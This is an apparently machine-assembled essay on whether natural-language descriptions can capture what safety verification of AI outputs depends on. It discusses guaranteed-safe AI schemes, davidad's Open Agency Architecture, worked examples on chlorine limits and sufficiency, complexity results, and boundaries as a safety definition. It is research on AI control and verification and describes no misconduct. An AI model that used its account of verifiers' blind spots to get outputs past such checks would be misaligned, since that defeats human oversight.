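# The semantic sufficiency hypothesis: can natural-language descriptions capture what matters for verifying AI safety?

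## The claim and the verification schemes that depend on it

The semantic sufficiency hypothesis is the claim that natural-language descriptions can capture everything about the world that safety depends on, well enough for verification. Verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving, usually with a machine's help, that a program or device has some stated property. Several researchers want to extend it to artificial intelligence by having a machine check a proof that an AI's output (a plan, a piece of code, a movement of a robot's arm) is safe before the output takes effect. Such a proof is always about a description of the world. If the description leaves out something that safety depends on, the output can still hurt someone even if the proof is flawless. Researchers therefore want to know what the description must contain and whether natural language can express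 it.

The difficulty is older than its application to AI. The computer scientist Paulson (2025) writes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that proving theorems about the real world means proving them about mathematical models of it, and that however accurate a model is today, things may go differently tomorrow. Forty years earlier, Smith (1985) had applied this point to military software in *The Limits of Correctness*. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. The alarm was dismissed, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argued that such a system depends both on how the program relates to the designers' model of the world and on how that model relates to the world. A proof of correctness covers only the first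 relation. Even if the designers of the 1960 system had written a formal specification and proved that their program met it, there is no reason to think the specification would have mentioned the moon.

However, the designers could easily have written "The moon reflects radar" if they had thought of it. The semantic sufficiency hypothesis concerns what people are able to write down, so even if it is true, a description can still omit something important that its writers didn't think of.

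### World model, safety specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the newer proposals a common form with three components. The world model describes, often mathematically, how the world behaves and how an AI's outputs would change it. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether an output meets the specification according to the world model.

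Household robots are among the examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give. Suppose a robot cooks for an elderly woman who is allergic to peanuts. The world model covers the kitchen, the food in it and what happens to her when she eats each ingredient. The safety specification rules out any meal that would set off her allergy. The robot proposes a recipe, the verifier checks it against the specification, and the robot may start cooking only if the check succeeds. Now suppose that the world model represents each dish only by its name, temperature and calories. Nobody could then write the safety specification, because the model does not represent ingredients. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification, though it can omit irrelevant details such as the colour of the kitchen walls. A safety-relevant difference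 is a difference between two situations that makes one safe and the other unsafe, such as the presence of peanuts in one of two otherwise identical sauces.

A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions given everything observed and done so far. A world model *m* takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the AI observes. A safety specification ψ assigns to each policy and world model a number ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. The world model returns a set of distributions because the modeller may not know the probabilities. For example, if the modeller cannot say how likely the woman is to stay in her chair or walk into the kitchen while the oil is hot, the verifier has to check the plan against both. A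 conservative verifier also rejects any output that could be unsafe given what the description leaves open, such as a plan to use a jar that has lost its label.

How strong a guarantee is then depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, the bound guarantees only about a 37 percent chance of safety.

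The scheme's critics mainly attack this dependence. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the three-part scheme only shifts the problem, since somebody must still convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not. Andrew Dickson adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get accurate enough data on the starting conditions.

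Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated objections of this kind. They reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The first reply seems right. The second doesn't show that people could audit such a model, because the accurate model inside a dangerous AI might consist of billions of numbers that no person can read. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and they suggest representing people by sets of possible behaviours. So accurate world models may well be possible in some form, but whether people can state and check them is a separate question,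 which depends partly on the expressive power of language.

### The Open Agency Architecture

The practice of stating such a requirement as a "sufficiency hypothesis" comes from David Dalrymple ("davidad"), the first-named author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In December 2022 he published *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of a plan for using powerful AI to end what he calls the acute risk period, roughly the years when someone could build an AI that causes a catastrophe. The plan separates jobs that a single trained system would normally do together. AI services first build a world model from scientific data and help people state what they want. Other AI services then search for policies that perform well according to that model and those wishes, and a separate layer acts in real time.

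The plan depends on a few named hypotheses. The Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that it is feasible to train a purely descriptive and predictive world model that "specifies enough critical dynamics accurately enough to end the acute risk period" and is also "fully understood by a collection of humans", in the way people understand existing science. The model would be "infra-Bayesian", which here means that it expresses uncertainty with sets of probability distributions. The companion Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis concerns the safety specification.

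The hypothesis does not call for a model of everything, since both uses of "enough" are relative to a purpose. A collection of people must understand the model, but no one person needs to follow all of it. "Purely descriptive" means that the model contains no judgments about what is good or bad. Dalrymple called the hypothesis speculative because the best-known systems that plan with a learned world model, such as the game-playing program MuZero, do not learn it in a form meant for people to read. He still thought the hypothesis much more plausible than the main alternative, extracting what a system knows from a network trained end to end.

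*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which Dalrymple proofread, restates the hypothesis more bluntly as the claim that people will be able to build a simulation precise enough that good behaviour inside it ensures good behaviour outside, with a tolerable amount of computing. Dalrymple's plan involves going through about two million scientific papers, of which only a handful contain crucial information. He expected the whole effort to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

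Readers of that explanation were doubtful. One, who had simulated quantum chemistry for years, objected that such simulations cannot reliably predict whether a material will be a superconductor, and that simulating a cube of matter one nanometre across can occupy hundreds of processor cores for days. Another asked whether the world model would have to include every undiscovered security flaw in every computer. The reply was that it would not, because the system would reject any action unless the model could rule out, with high confidence, that the action exploited such a flaw. This is the conservative verifier described earlier, which also rejects a good deal of useful work.

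The chemist's objection counts against Scientific Sufficiency but not against the sufficiency of language, because the equations of quantum mechanics fit in a textbook even though working out their consequences takes days. Conversely, Scientific Sufficiency could hold where semantic sufficiency fails, since a team might understand a world model well enough to trust it even though some of its parts were learned from data and nobody could put them into words. But "understood as science is understood" depends heavily on language, because scientists share most of what they understand by writing it down.

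Dalrymple added a note in March 2024 saying that the draft was largely outdated by his thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Two months later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* kept the division of labour between world model, safety specification and verifier.

### Where ordinary language comes in

Natural language, in the sense that matters here, is ordinary human language together with the numbers, formulas and technical terms that its speakers add to it. A chemistry textbook is in natural language. A formal language has exact rules of grammar and meaning, so that a machine can check what follows from what. "Never give her anything with peanuts in it" is natural language. A formal counterpart is

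∀*x* (Served(*x*) → ¬Contains(*x*, peanut)),

which reads: for every *x*, if the robot serves *x*, then *x* does not contain peanut. Given the further statement Contains(satay, peanut), a machine can derive that the robot must not serve the satay. It cannot derive whether a trace of peanut from a shared knife counts as containing peanut. That depends on what the person who wrote the formula meant by "Contains", and the natural way for her to settle it is to write another sentence of English.

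A sentence also differs from its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* defines a semantic theory as one that assigns contents to the expressions of a language. "This has nuts in it" and its German translation are different sentences with the same content, while the English sentence has different contents on a cake tin and on a toolbox. People type sentences into files and machines process those sentences, but safety depends on their content.

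Ordinary language enters the verification schemes at several points, most obviously in the requirements. *Natural Hoare Logic* (2021) gives the example of a medical infusion pump. The people who understand its dangers typically state the safety requirements in natural language, but verification needs them in a formal language. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes robot projects that still begin with free-text accounts of how people and robots will interact, and calls turning these into verifiable requirements an open challenge. Dalrymple's architecture assigns this step to AI services called elicitors, which help people express their wishes in the formal language of the world model.

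In the discussion under his post, an objector questioned the need for that step, arguing that people have no formal specification of their wishes and judge long formal statements badly. The objector suggested referring directly to the informal ways people tell good plans from bad. Dalrymple answered that those informal ways are full of errors and inconsistent, both between people and within one person. He cited the law, where drawing increasingly formal lines around bad conduct had done much good. But statutes are mostly written in ordinary language, so the precedent supports making that language stricter at least as well as it supports replacing it.

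Knowledge of how the world works also comes in words, most plainly in the two million papers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues also discuss having large language models write world models as probabilistic programs (programs that include chance events), and they suggest favouring theories that can be translated into natural language and back with little error. People can inspect a theory that can be translated this way. Dalrymple warned that anyone using AI assistants for this purpose must still understand the formal model itself rather than rely on a language model's account of it, because such accounts are often untrue.

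Some designs give language a larger role. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes the Scientist AI, whose world model has variables that are natural-language statements, each true or false.

### The hypothesis and its five conditions

Each of these designs assumes, more or less openly, that natural-language descriptions can capture what safety depends on. The semantic sufficiency hypothesis is the explicit form of this assumption. In the kitchen example, it means that for every difference between a meal that would harm the woman and one that would not, somebody could write a description that captures the difference, and a verifier could use it.

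The label is not a standard term, even though researchers rely widely on the assumption. Where the phrase "semantic sufficiency" does occur, it can mean something else. In *What Should a Navigator Remember* (2026), a paper on robots that navigate by verbal instructions, premises *K* are semantically sufficient for a statement *Q* when

∅ ≠ Ker(*K*) ⊆ Ker(*Q*),

where Ker(*F*) is the set of hypotheses about the surroundings that are compatible with *F*. In words, the premises do not contradict each other, and *Q* holds in every situation that they leave open. That is a test of whether a particular stock of statements settles a particular question. The hypothesis at issue here is much bolder, since it concerns whether language can supply an adequate stock for every question on which safety turns.

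The five conditions below separate the unrelated ways in which a claim this broad can fail. This breakdown is not taken from any of the works above.

- Expressibility: some sentence states each safety-relevant difference.
- Brevity: the description is short enough to write, read and use.
- Shared meaning: writers, readers and machines take the description to say the same thing.
- Ascertainability: someone or something can find out, or estimate reliably, whether the description is true.
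- Faithful formalisation: a formal version of the description keeps its intended meaning.

Smith's other example, a contract for a refrigerator, illustrates how much a short specification can leave out. The buyer asks for an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, a maximum power consumption, a price and a volume. She does not say that the refrigerator must be solid or quiet, or that it must not fling objects across the room when someone opens the door. Each of these requirements is easy to state, but Smith thought it impossible in general to include everything the buyer wants. He held that contracts between people work only because common sense covers the rest.

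A failure of faithful formalisation is the hardest to notice, because the checker still reports success. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that a sound checker provides false assurance when it receives a wrongly translated formula. Smith also gives a small example. A programmer wants to factor numbers and specifies that, given *C*, the program must produce *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. He proves that his program meets the specification, gives it 14, and gets back 1 and 14. He amends the specification to exclude 1, but a program that answers −1 and −14 satisfies the new version. Hardly anyone would have misunderstood the English request "factor 14".

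## What it means for a description to be sufficient

Before asking whether natural language captures what safety depends on, one needs an exact account of "captures". Take a set *W* of possible worlds, where a world is a complete way for things to be at the moment when a verifier must accept or reject an output. Each world has a label, safe or unsafe, according to whether the output would do unacceptable harm there. Take also a language *L*, which for this purpose is just a set of sentences, each true or false in every world. Two worlds *w* and *v* are indistinguishable in *L* (in symbols, *w* ~ *v*) if exactly the same sentences of *L* are true in both. The language is sufficient if no two indistinguishable worlds differ in safety:

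*w* ~ *v* ⇒ safe(*w*) = safe(*v*), for all *w* and *v* in *W*.

Stated exactly, the expressibility condition is that for any safe world and any unsafe world, some sentence is true in one and false in the other. In the kitchen example, a language limited to names, temperatures and calories fails this condition because it has no sentence such as "The sauce contains peanuts".

A language is sufficient exactly when some rule turns the list of true sentences into the correct safety label. If worlds with the same list always have the same label, the rule can return that label. If two such worlds have different labels, every rule treats them alike and gets one wrong. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, proves a general version of this, in which a shortened list of inputs must still determine the best actions in every state. One example in the paper is a delivery form with fields for the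 address and whether the parcel needs a signature. Without the signature field, two orders look the same even though the courier must hand one over and may leave the other on the doorstep, so no rule that reads only the address gets both right. Proving sufficiency therefore requires ruling out every such pair, since a single one refutes it.

Whether a language passes also depends on which worlds *W* contains. If every jar in the kitchen is correctly labelled in all of these worlds, the labels are enough to tell whether a sauce contains peanuts, but they stop being enough once *W* includes worlds with mislabelled jars. Simas measured a similar effect on a decision tree (a classifier that answers by a sequence of simple tests) that recognises handwritten digits. The tree reads each image as sixteen blocks, each at one of four levels. Eleven blocks are enough to determine its answer on the 510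 distinct test images, but fifteen are needed on all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. Some of those inputs don't look like plausible handwriting, so requiring fifteen blocks may be needlessly strict. The designers of the early-warning station at Thule made the opposite mistake by leaving a rising moon out of the situations they considered. Among those situations, a vocabulary of radar echoes may well have looked sufficient.

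*What Should a Navigator Remember* uses a narrower notion of semantic sufficiency, which concerns whether given premises entail the answer to one question. That notion is compatible with this definition because the situations that fit a world's complete description in *L* are exactly the worlds that *L* cannot distinguish from it. *L* is therefore sufficient in the present sense if and only if, for every world in *W*, the complete true description entails either that the output is safe or that it is unsafe. A language that fails this test can still settle many individual cases. Entailment also does not guarantee that a machine will draw the conclusion. *What Should a Navigator Remember* points out that a robot may go wrong because it never gathered the necessary evidence, discarded it when compressing its memory, or kept it but could not interpret it.

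### Chlorine in the water supply

Suppose a control system proposes to open a valve and send water to a town. The chlorine concentration is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 milligrams per litre (mg/L), and water above 5 mg/L is unsafe. An operator describes the concentration only as "low" (less than 2 mg/L), "moderate" (2 to 6) or "high" (more than 6). Even if everyone at the waterworks has agreed on these limits, so that the words are not vague, the vocabulary is insufficient because "moderate" covers both safe water at 3 mg/L and unsafe water at 5.5 mg/L.

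A conservative verifier approves only water described as "low". It never approves unsafe water, but it rejects 60 percent of the safe cases, because water is safe from 0 to 5 mg/L and everything from 2 to 5 is described as "moderate". A more permissive verifier that also approved "moderate" water would reject no safe water, but one in six of its approvals would be unsafe. No verifier that receives only these descriptions can avoid both kinds of error.

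Now suppose the operator reports the concentration from a meter that reads in steps of 0.4 mg/L. Of the 25 steps, only the one from 4.8 to 5.2 contains both safe and unsafe water. The conservative verifier rejects everything in that step, including the safe water between 4.8 and 5, which is 4 percent of the safe cases. The operator can still report the reading in English, as in "The concentration is between 4.4 and 4.8 milligrams per litre", so the improvement comes from a more precise description in natural language. Showing that everyday adjectives are too vague to mark a safety limit is therefore not enough to refute the semantic sufficiency hypothesis.

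Finer steps are not always better. Steps of 1 mg/L are coarser than steps of 0.4 mg/L, but they lose no safe cases because one of their edges falls exactly on the limit.

| What the verifier hears | Range with both safe and unsafe water | Safe cases refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 10 mg/L | 100% |
| Low, moderate or high | 2 to 6 mg/L | 60% |
| A reading in steps of 0.4 mg/L | 4.8 to 5.2 mg/L | 4% |
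| A reading in steps of 1 mg/L | None | 0% |

Designers can place the edges well only if they know where the danger begins. Suppose that the limit were 10/3 mg/L, which no finite decimal equals, and that the language had only finite decimals. It would still be sufficient by the definition, since some decimal lies between any safe concentration and any unsafe one. Yet the closer the water came to the limit, the more digits the reading would need, and with any fixed number of digits one mixed step would remain. A language can thus satisfy expressibility and fail brevity. (Here the cure is easy, because English also has fractions.)

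In all these cases, the town lost useful water because the verifier's vocabulary was insufficient, but nobody was poisoned. That safety depends on the verifier correctly treating "moderate" as a mixed description. If the engineers had wrongly believed that "moderate" stopped at 5, the verifier would have approved it, and people would have drunk water at 5.5 mg/L. The description must also be true. A meter that can be wrong by 0.2 mg/L in either direction creates a new mixed range around the limit, even if the steps are well placed.

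Refusal must also be harmless, and a town cannot go without water for long. Some systems have no harmless way to refuse. Simas describes a vehicle controller with two hazard sensors, each reading 0 or 1. The vehicle should brake when both read 0, steer when only the second reads 1, and continue in the remaining cases. Without the second sensor, the situations that call for braking and for steering look identical. The controller still has to do something, and any choice will be wrong in at least one of them.

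### Chance and tolerance

Even a complete description of the present rarely settles whether harm will follow. Too much chlorine makes some people ill and leaves others unaffected. To allow for this, let *X* be the full state of the world when the verifier decides, *D* the description of it, and *H* the event that harm follows. The description is sufficient in the probabilistic sense if

P(*H* | *D*, *X*) = P(*H* | *D*).

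The equation means that, for someone who knows the description, no further fact about the present changes the probability of harm. It covers only the present because a later fact, such as "Three people fell ill the next day", would change almost any estimate. If, for simplicity, we count any water above 5 mg/L as harmful, the word "moderate" gives a probability of harm of one quarter. A reading of 3 mg/L lowers it to zero, so the word was insufficient. When the full state always determines whether harm follows, the equation reduces to the earlier definition, except for worlds with zero probability. A sufficient description may still leave a 30 percent chance of harm, but looking at anything else beforehand would not improve that estimate.

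The idea comes from statistics, where Ronald Fisher introduced it in 1920. A statistic is a quantity calculated from data, and it is sufficient for an unknown if it contains all the information the data provide about that unknown. If someone tosses a bent coin a hundred times and the tosses are independent, the number of heads is sufficient for the coin's bias, because the order of the tosses adds no information about it. Here the description corresponds to the number of heads, and harm corresponds to the bias. Most facts about a kitchen or a waterworks correspond to what statisticians call nuisance parameters, which are unknowns that nobody wants to estimate for their own sake. *Comparison of Experiments and Information Measures* (Goel and DeGroot, 1979) develops a definition of sufficiency for problems that contain them.

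A language usually loses something, so it is also useful to compare languages with each other. In statistics, an experiment is any procedure whose results have definite probabilities in each possible state of the world, such as reading a meter or asking the operator for a word. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) counts one experiment as more informative than another if every risk (expected loss) attainable with the second is attainable with the first. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the modern statement that this is equivalent to the second experiment being a garbling of the first, which means that one can produce the second result from the first result alone, perhaps by adding noise.

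The operator's three words are a garbling of the meter's readings, which come in steps of 0.4 mg/L. The cutoffs between the words, 2 and 6 mg/L, both fall on edges between steps, so anyone can turn a reading into the right word but can't recover the reading from the word. The meter is therefore at least as useful as the words for every purpose. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) explains that sufficiency belongs to the special case in which one experiment is a noiseless garbling of another. A true description is a noiseless garbling of the full state of the world, and the question is whether it loses anything that matters for safety.

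Often neither of two experiments is a garbling of the other. A reading in steps of 0.4 does not always reveal which step of 1 the water falls in, or vice versa. But safety depends only on whether the water is above or below 5 mg/L. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that when there are only two hypotheses, the various ways of comparing experiments agree and can be expressed in terms of the two kinds of error, which at the waterworks are approving unsafe water and refusing safe water. Steps of 1 are strictly better than steps of 0.4 for the safety question, although they are worse for someone who wants to know whether the concentration is above 0.4. The semantic sufficiency hypothesis concerns only what matters for safety, so it is much more modest than a claim that language preserves everything useful to anyone.

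For experiments that are not comparable, Mariucci (2016) recounts, the statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure called deficiency. Roughly, it is the largest extra risk that someone might have to accept by using one experiment instead of the other, for losses of limited size. The same idea gives a tolerant version of sufficiency for a single question. Let *R*(*X*) be the expected loss of the best verifier that knows the full state, and *R*(*D*) that of the best verifier that knows only the description. The description is sufficient within a tolerance ε if

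*R*(*D*) − *R*(*X*) ≤ ε.

Suppose that refusing safe water carries a loss of 1 and approving unsafe water a loss of 10. A verifier that knows the exact concentration loses nothing. With only the three words, the best policy is to refuse moderate water, and the expected loss is 0.3 because 30 percent of all cases are both moderate and safe. With readings in steps of 0.4, the expected loss is 0.02. At a tolerance of 0.05, the readings are therefore sufficient and the words are not. Sufficiency also depends on the loss assigned to each error. If approving unsafe water carried less than three times the loss of refusing safe water, the best policy would be to approve moderate water.

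An average of this kind can hide a failure that is certain to occur in one situation. In the vehicle example, Simas gives the correct action a score of 4 in three of the four equally likely situations and a score of 2 in the one that calls for steering. All other actions score 0. With both sensors, the average score is 3.5. Without the second sensor, the controller does best by braking whenever the first sensor reads 0, and the average falls only to 3, even though the vehicle now brakes every time it should steer. A safety tolerance should therefore limit the loss in each situation, or penalize harm very heavily, as a conservative verifier does in effect.

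Simas also considers a different kind of tolerance, which accepts every action whose score is close enough to the best. That tolerance changes nothing until it reaches the smallest gap in score between a best action and an inferior one. In the vehicle example that gap is 2 units, so a tolerance below 2 would not let the engineers remove the sensor.

### The triviality objection

If harm is what makes a world unsafe, the sentence "Nobody is harmed" is true in every safe world and false in every unsafe one. Any language that contains this sentence can therefore distinguish safe worlds from unsafe ones, which makes it sufficient. English contains it, so the semantic sufficiency hypothesis seems to be true by definition and therefore uninformative.

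"Nobody is harmed" does meet the definition of a sufficient description. In Simas's framework, this follows from a theorem. If we group together all the states that require the same response, the name of the group is the coarsest description from which we can still recover the response. For safety there are two groups, and "Nobody is harmed" names one of them. The finest possible description, the complete state of the world, is also trivially sufficient. A verifier can't use either description. Nobody could collect the complete state, and the verifier is supposed to find out whether anybody will be harmed from things it can measure, such as the chlorine level at a waterworks.

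The hypothesis is substantive only if it requires the same sentences to meet all five conditions: expressibility, brevity, shared meaning, ascertainability and faithful formalisation. Sentences that meet one condition are easy to find. For example, "Nobody is harmed" states the safety-relevant difference, and "The jar is on the shelf" is easy to ascertain. A verifier needs a set of sentences that people can check in time and that together determine whether anyone will be harmed.

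The objector may answer that this turns a claim about language into a claim about knowledge. That is partly right. If nobody can measure the chlorine, the problem is the instruments, and a better vocabulary won't help. But the hypothesis is that language can capture what matters *well enough for verification*, and a verifier can't use a sentence whose truth nobody can estimate. It makes sense to keep the conditions separate, so that a missing instrument doesn't count as evidence that language is inadequate.

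"Nobody is harmed" can still serve as the safety specification, but the world model has to connect it to sentences that somebody can check, such as one stating what concentration of chlorine makes people ill. In the notation of the navigation paper, *Q* is "Nobody is harmed", the premises *K* are checkable facts and general laws, and the verifier looks for a proof that *K* entails *Q*. The proof cannot simply assume *Q*, because the paper does not treat a requested outcome as a fact that already holds. For example, a robot told to go to the kitchen cannot infer from the instruction that it is there.

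### The cost of checking sufficiency

Suppose engineers have a complete formal model of a situation, made up of yes-or-no facts, a list of possible actions, and a compact circuit that calculates how good each action is in each state. They want to know whether a shorter list of facts would always lead to the same best actions. Simas shows that this problem is coNP-complete, even with only two actions and a single omitted fact. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a pair of states that agree on the shorter list but have different best actions. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in coNP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

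The proof starts from any logical formula φ with yes-or-no variables and adds one more variable, *x*₀. The system can accept or reject. Rejecting always scores 0. Accepting scores 1 unless *x*₀ = 1 and φ is false, in which case it scores 0. Accepting is therefore the only best action wherever φ is true, regardless of *x*₀, but where φ is false, it ties with rejecting if *x*₀ = 1. So the engineers can drop *x*₀ exactly when φ is true for every assignment of its variables, and checking this is a standard coNP-complete problem.

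The basic difficulty was known before this preprint. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) proved that checking whether a set of input features always determines a model's output is coNP-complete for neural networks, and even for perceptrons, which only compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a threshold.

These results concern the worst case. The theorem about dropping one fact assumes that the number of states is finite, that every combination of facts is possible, and that the shorter list must preserve all the best actions, including ties. An earlier preprint, *Computational Complexity of Physical Information Sufficiency* (Simas, 2026), limits its results to single decisions whose later consequences do not matter, and gives counterexamples showing that they do not always extend to decisions made in several steps. A robot that cooks a meal takes many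 steps, each of which changes the kitchen, so those results do not apply to it directly.

There are also important cases in which checking is fast:

- The engineers have a full table of states and scores. The time is then moderate relative to the size of the table, though 30 yes-or-no facts already produce more than a billion rows.
- The score is the sum of one part that depends only on the action and another that depends only on the state. The best action is then the same everywhere, and no facts are needed.
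- The facts affect the decision through small groups arranged like a tree, so that many local checks add up to a complete one.
- The facts are interchangeable, so that only the number of facts with each value matters.

Bassan and colleagues also found that decision trees are such a case. The digit classifier has 121 end points, so comparing at most 7,260 pairs of them covers all 4.3 billion inputs.

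A language can be sufficient even if nobody can prove it, so none of this counts against the semantic sufficiency hypothesis itself. It does count against building a vast, unstructured world model first and working out afterwards which facts a description can leave out. People who describe a kitchen in English are even worse off, because they have no complete list of possible worlds on which to run the check.

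A verifier often doesn't need the general answer. To approve one recipe, it only has to establish that the description of this kitchen rules out harm. Bassan and colleagues compare the single-case and general problems for classifiers. For perceptrons, checking whether certain known features settle a single case takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows moderately with the size of the model, but checking the same features for all cases is coNP-complete. For neural networks with hidden layers, both problems are coNP-complete. If the world model is a large neural network, considering one case at a time therefore does not avoid this difficulty in general.

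Simas recommends building the required response from chosen inputs, so that anyone can see what it depends on. For example, a rule that closes the valve whenever the chlorine exceeds 5 mg/L depends only on the chlorine concentration. (A practical rule would also limit how long the concentration may stay high, which requires a formal language that can refer to time.) The concentration is sufficient for applying that rule, but whether it is sufficient for protecting the people who drink the water depends on what else is in the pipes. If there is lead in them, the rule will still open the valve as long as the chlorine is within the limit.

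## How much of the world safety requires us to describe

How much engineers must describe to protect a town's drinking water depends on what they count as safety. A specification that only had to rule out mass poisoning could be far shorter than one that covered everything people want from a water supply, including taste, price and whose street is dug up first. The fewer features safety depends on, the easier the semantic sufficiency hypothesis is to defend, and Dalrymple explicitly claimed in a 2022 plan that a set of features people can understand is enough.

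### The Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis

"Deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions. As davidad (Dalrymple's online name) stated it, the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is that there exists a set of human-understandable features, each of which gives a finite course of events in the world model a score of zero or less. Zero means no violation, and lower scores mean worse ones. The features must meet two requirements:

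- If all the scores are near zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable. (Existential safety means, roughly, that nothing wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future.)
- Keeping the scores at zero is feasible with high probability, using technology within the reach of science.

These requirements are in tension. A feature that counted every human death as a violation would protect people very well if anyone could keep the count at zero, but nobody can. An empty list of features is easy to satisfy but provides no protection.

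Dalrymple hopes for a property *Q* that is implied by everything people would endorse if they knew more and thought longer, and that itself implies the AI doesn't kill everyone. He wants *Q* to limit some of the worst outcomes and to guarantee a minimum of good ones, for example that everyone has the resources for at least their previous standard of living. Specifying that guarantee alone requires a good deal of economics.

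The argument for a short specification has three premises:

1. Preventing catastrophe requires stating much less than all human values.
2. The catastrophes share features that people can state.
3. Keeping those features near zero is enough to prevent the catastrophes.

There is a good case that preventing catastrophe takes less than stating all human values. *Safety First*, a collection of passages on Dalrymple's plan that he endorsed, includes his example that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. A reader of the collection compared the problem to running a zoo. The manual for not killing an orangutan probably takes a few hundred pages at most and overlaps heavily with the one for humans, whereas about half of the Dewey Decimal System deals with making humans happy. The reader thought this brevity mattered only for building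 a mathematical framework on top, since language models can absorb the whole library. A verifier is such a framework, so brevity matters here. However, the zoo manual is written for keepers who want the orangutan to live, and its rules would allow a person to be kept alive but confined.

### Boundaries as a definition of safety

Dalrymple's main candidate for a feature that catastrophes share and people can describe is the violation of boundaries, an idea he takes from Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* illustrates it with a bacterium, which survives only while its membrane is intact. People can protect the membrane without knowing what, if anything, the bacterium prefers. Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences.

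In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a boundary as an approximate, directed Markov blanket. In a probabilistic model, a Markov blanket is a set of variables *B* that separates the inside *I* of something from its outside *O*:

P(*I*, *O* | *B*) = P(*I* | *B*) · P(*O* | *B*).

Once you know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside gives you no more information about the inside. If the blanket *B* covers a woman's skin and senses, the weather affects her thoughts only through what she feels, sees and hears. "Directed" means that some parts of the blanket carry influence inward, as eyes do, and others carry it outward, as hands do.

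Dalrymple defines a boundary violation by comparing the predictions of two models. The first is a simple model in which all influence on people passes through their boundaries. The second is the best model that has the same variables but lets influence cross the boundaries in any way. An action violates a boundary if it makes the first model's predictions worse relative to the second's. Ordinary speech doesn't violate a boundary, because the simple model already includes hearing, but a sound loud enough to cause injury does, because it changes the listener in ways that the model of hearing doesn't cover.

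A reader of *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* tested the idea on seven cases, and Dalrymple's answers reveal large gaps. Enclosing someone's house in concrete would probably count as piercing a boundary, because people can normally walk out into the street. Destroying all of someone's food almost surely wouldn't count, and withholding a cure from a dying person definitely wouldn't. An AI could therefore starve people without piercing a boundary. Dalrymple concluded that the specification also needs a handful of positive goals, such as supplying clean water and food and keeping the atmosphere hospitable. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* he agreed that protecting boundaries isn't sufficient for all of safety, and that the rest would probably include clean water, clean air and "a tractably small set of other desiderata". Nobody in that exchange gives a reason to think the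 set is small, although the hypothesis depends on its being small.

In other cases the definition forbids too much, such as a surgeon cutting through a patient's skin to remove a tumour. Dalrymple would handle this with "boundary protocols", rules under which people can consent to a violation, but he doesn't yet see how to work out the mathematics. One reader asked how much of a toxin has to reach someone before it counts as crossing a boundary, given that we all breathe carbon dioxide at each other and many of us serve alcohol. Another pointed out that cells let in some viruses as well as nutrients, and couldn't distinguish infection from feeding without mentioning preferences, which boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

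Researchers also disagree about whether a Markov blanket can pick out a person. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Abram Demski presents an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. In a purely physical model, the variables describe places at particular times, and a blanket is a fixed selection of those variables. Suppose a woman will walk to the kitchen if the phone rings and otherwise stay in her chair. No fixed selection of places and times contains all of her and nothing else in both cases. A modeller could start with variables that follow the woman wherever she goes, but that model would already identify her, so the blanket wouldn't be needed to find her.

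John Wentworth replied that a blanket can consist of any suitable variables, even ones a modeller calculates from the physical state. One such variable is the temperature of her skin, wherever it happens to be. Demski then conceded that the argument had relied on an unnecessary assumption, though he doubted that such variables would keep the causal direction Critch needs to tell inputs from outputs. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* records that he saw no suitable existing framework but no fundamental obstacle to finding one, and that three other researchers disagreed strongly with his criticism.

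Verification may not require settling this dispute, because people can specify who is who in the world model. Dalrymple's main plan is for humans to help choose the model's objects, and he suggests that boundaries could be a layer of interpretation on top. People would then use ordinary words such as "her skin" to locate the person, and would need mathematics only to specify what must not happen to her.

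### Unlisted hazards

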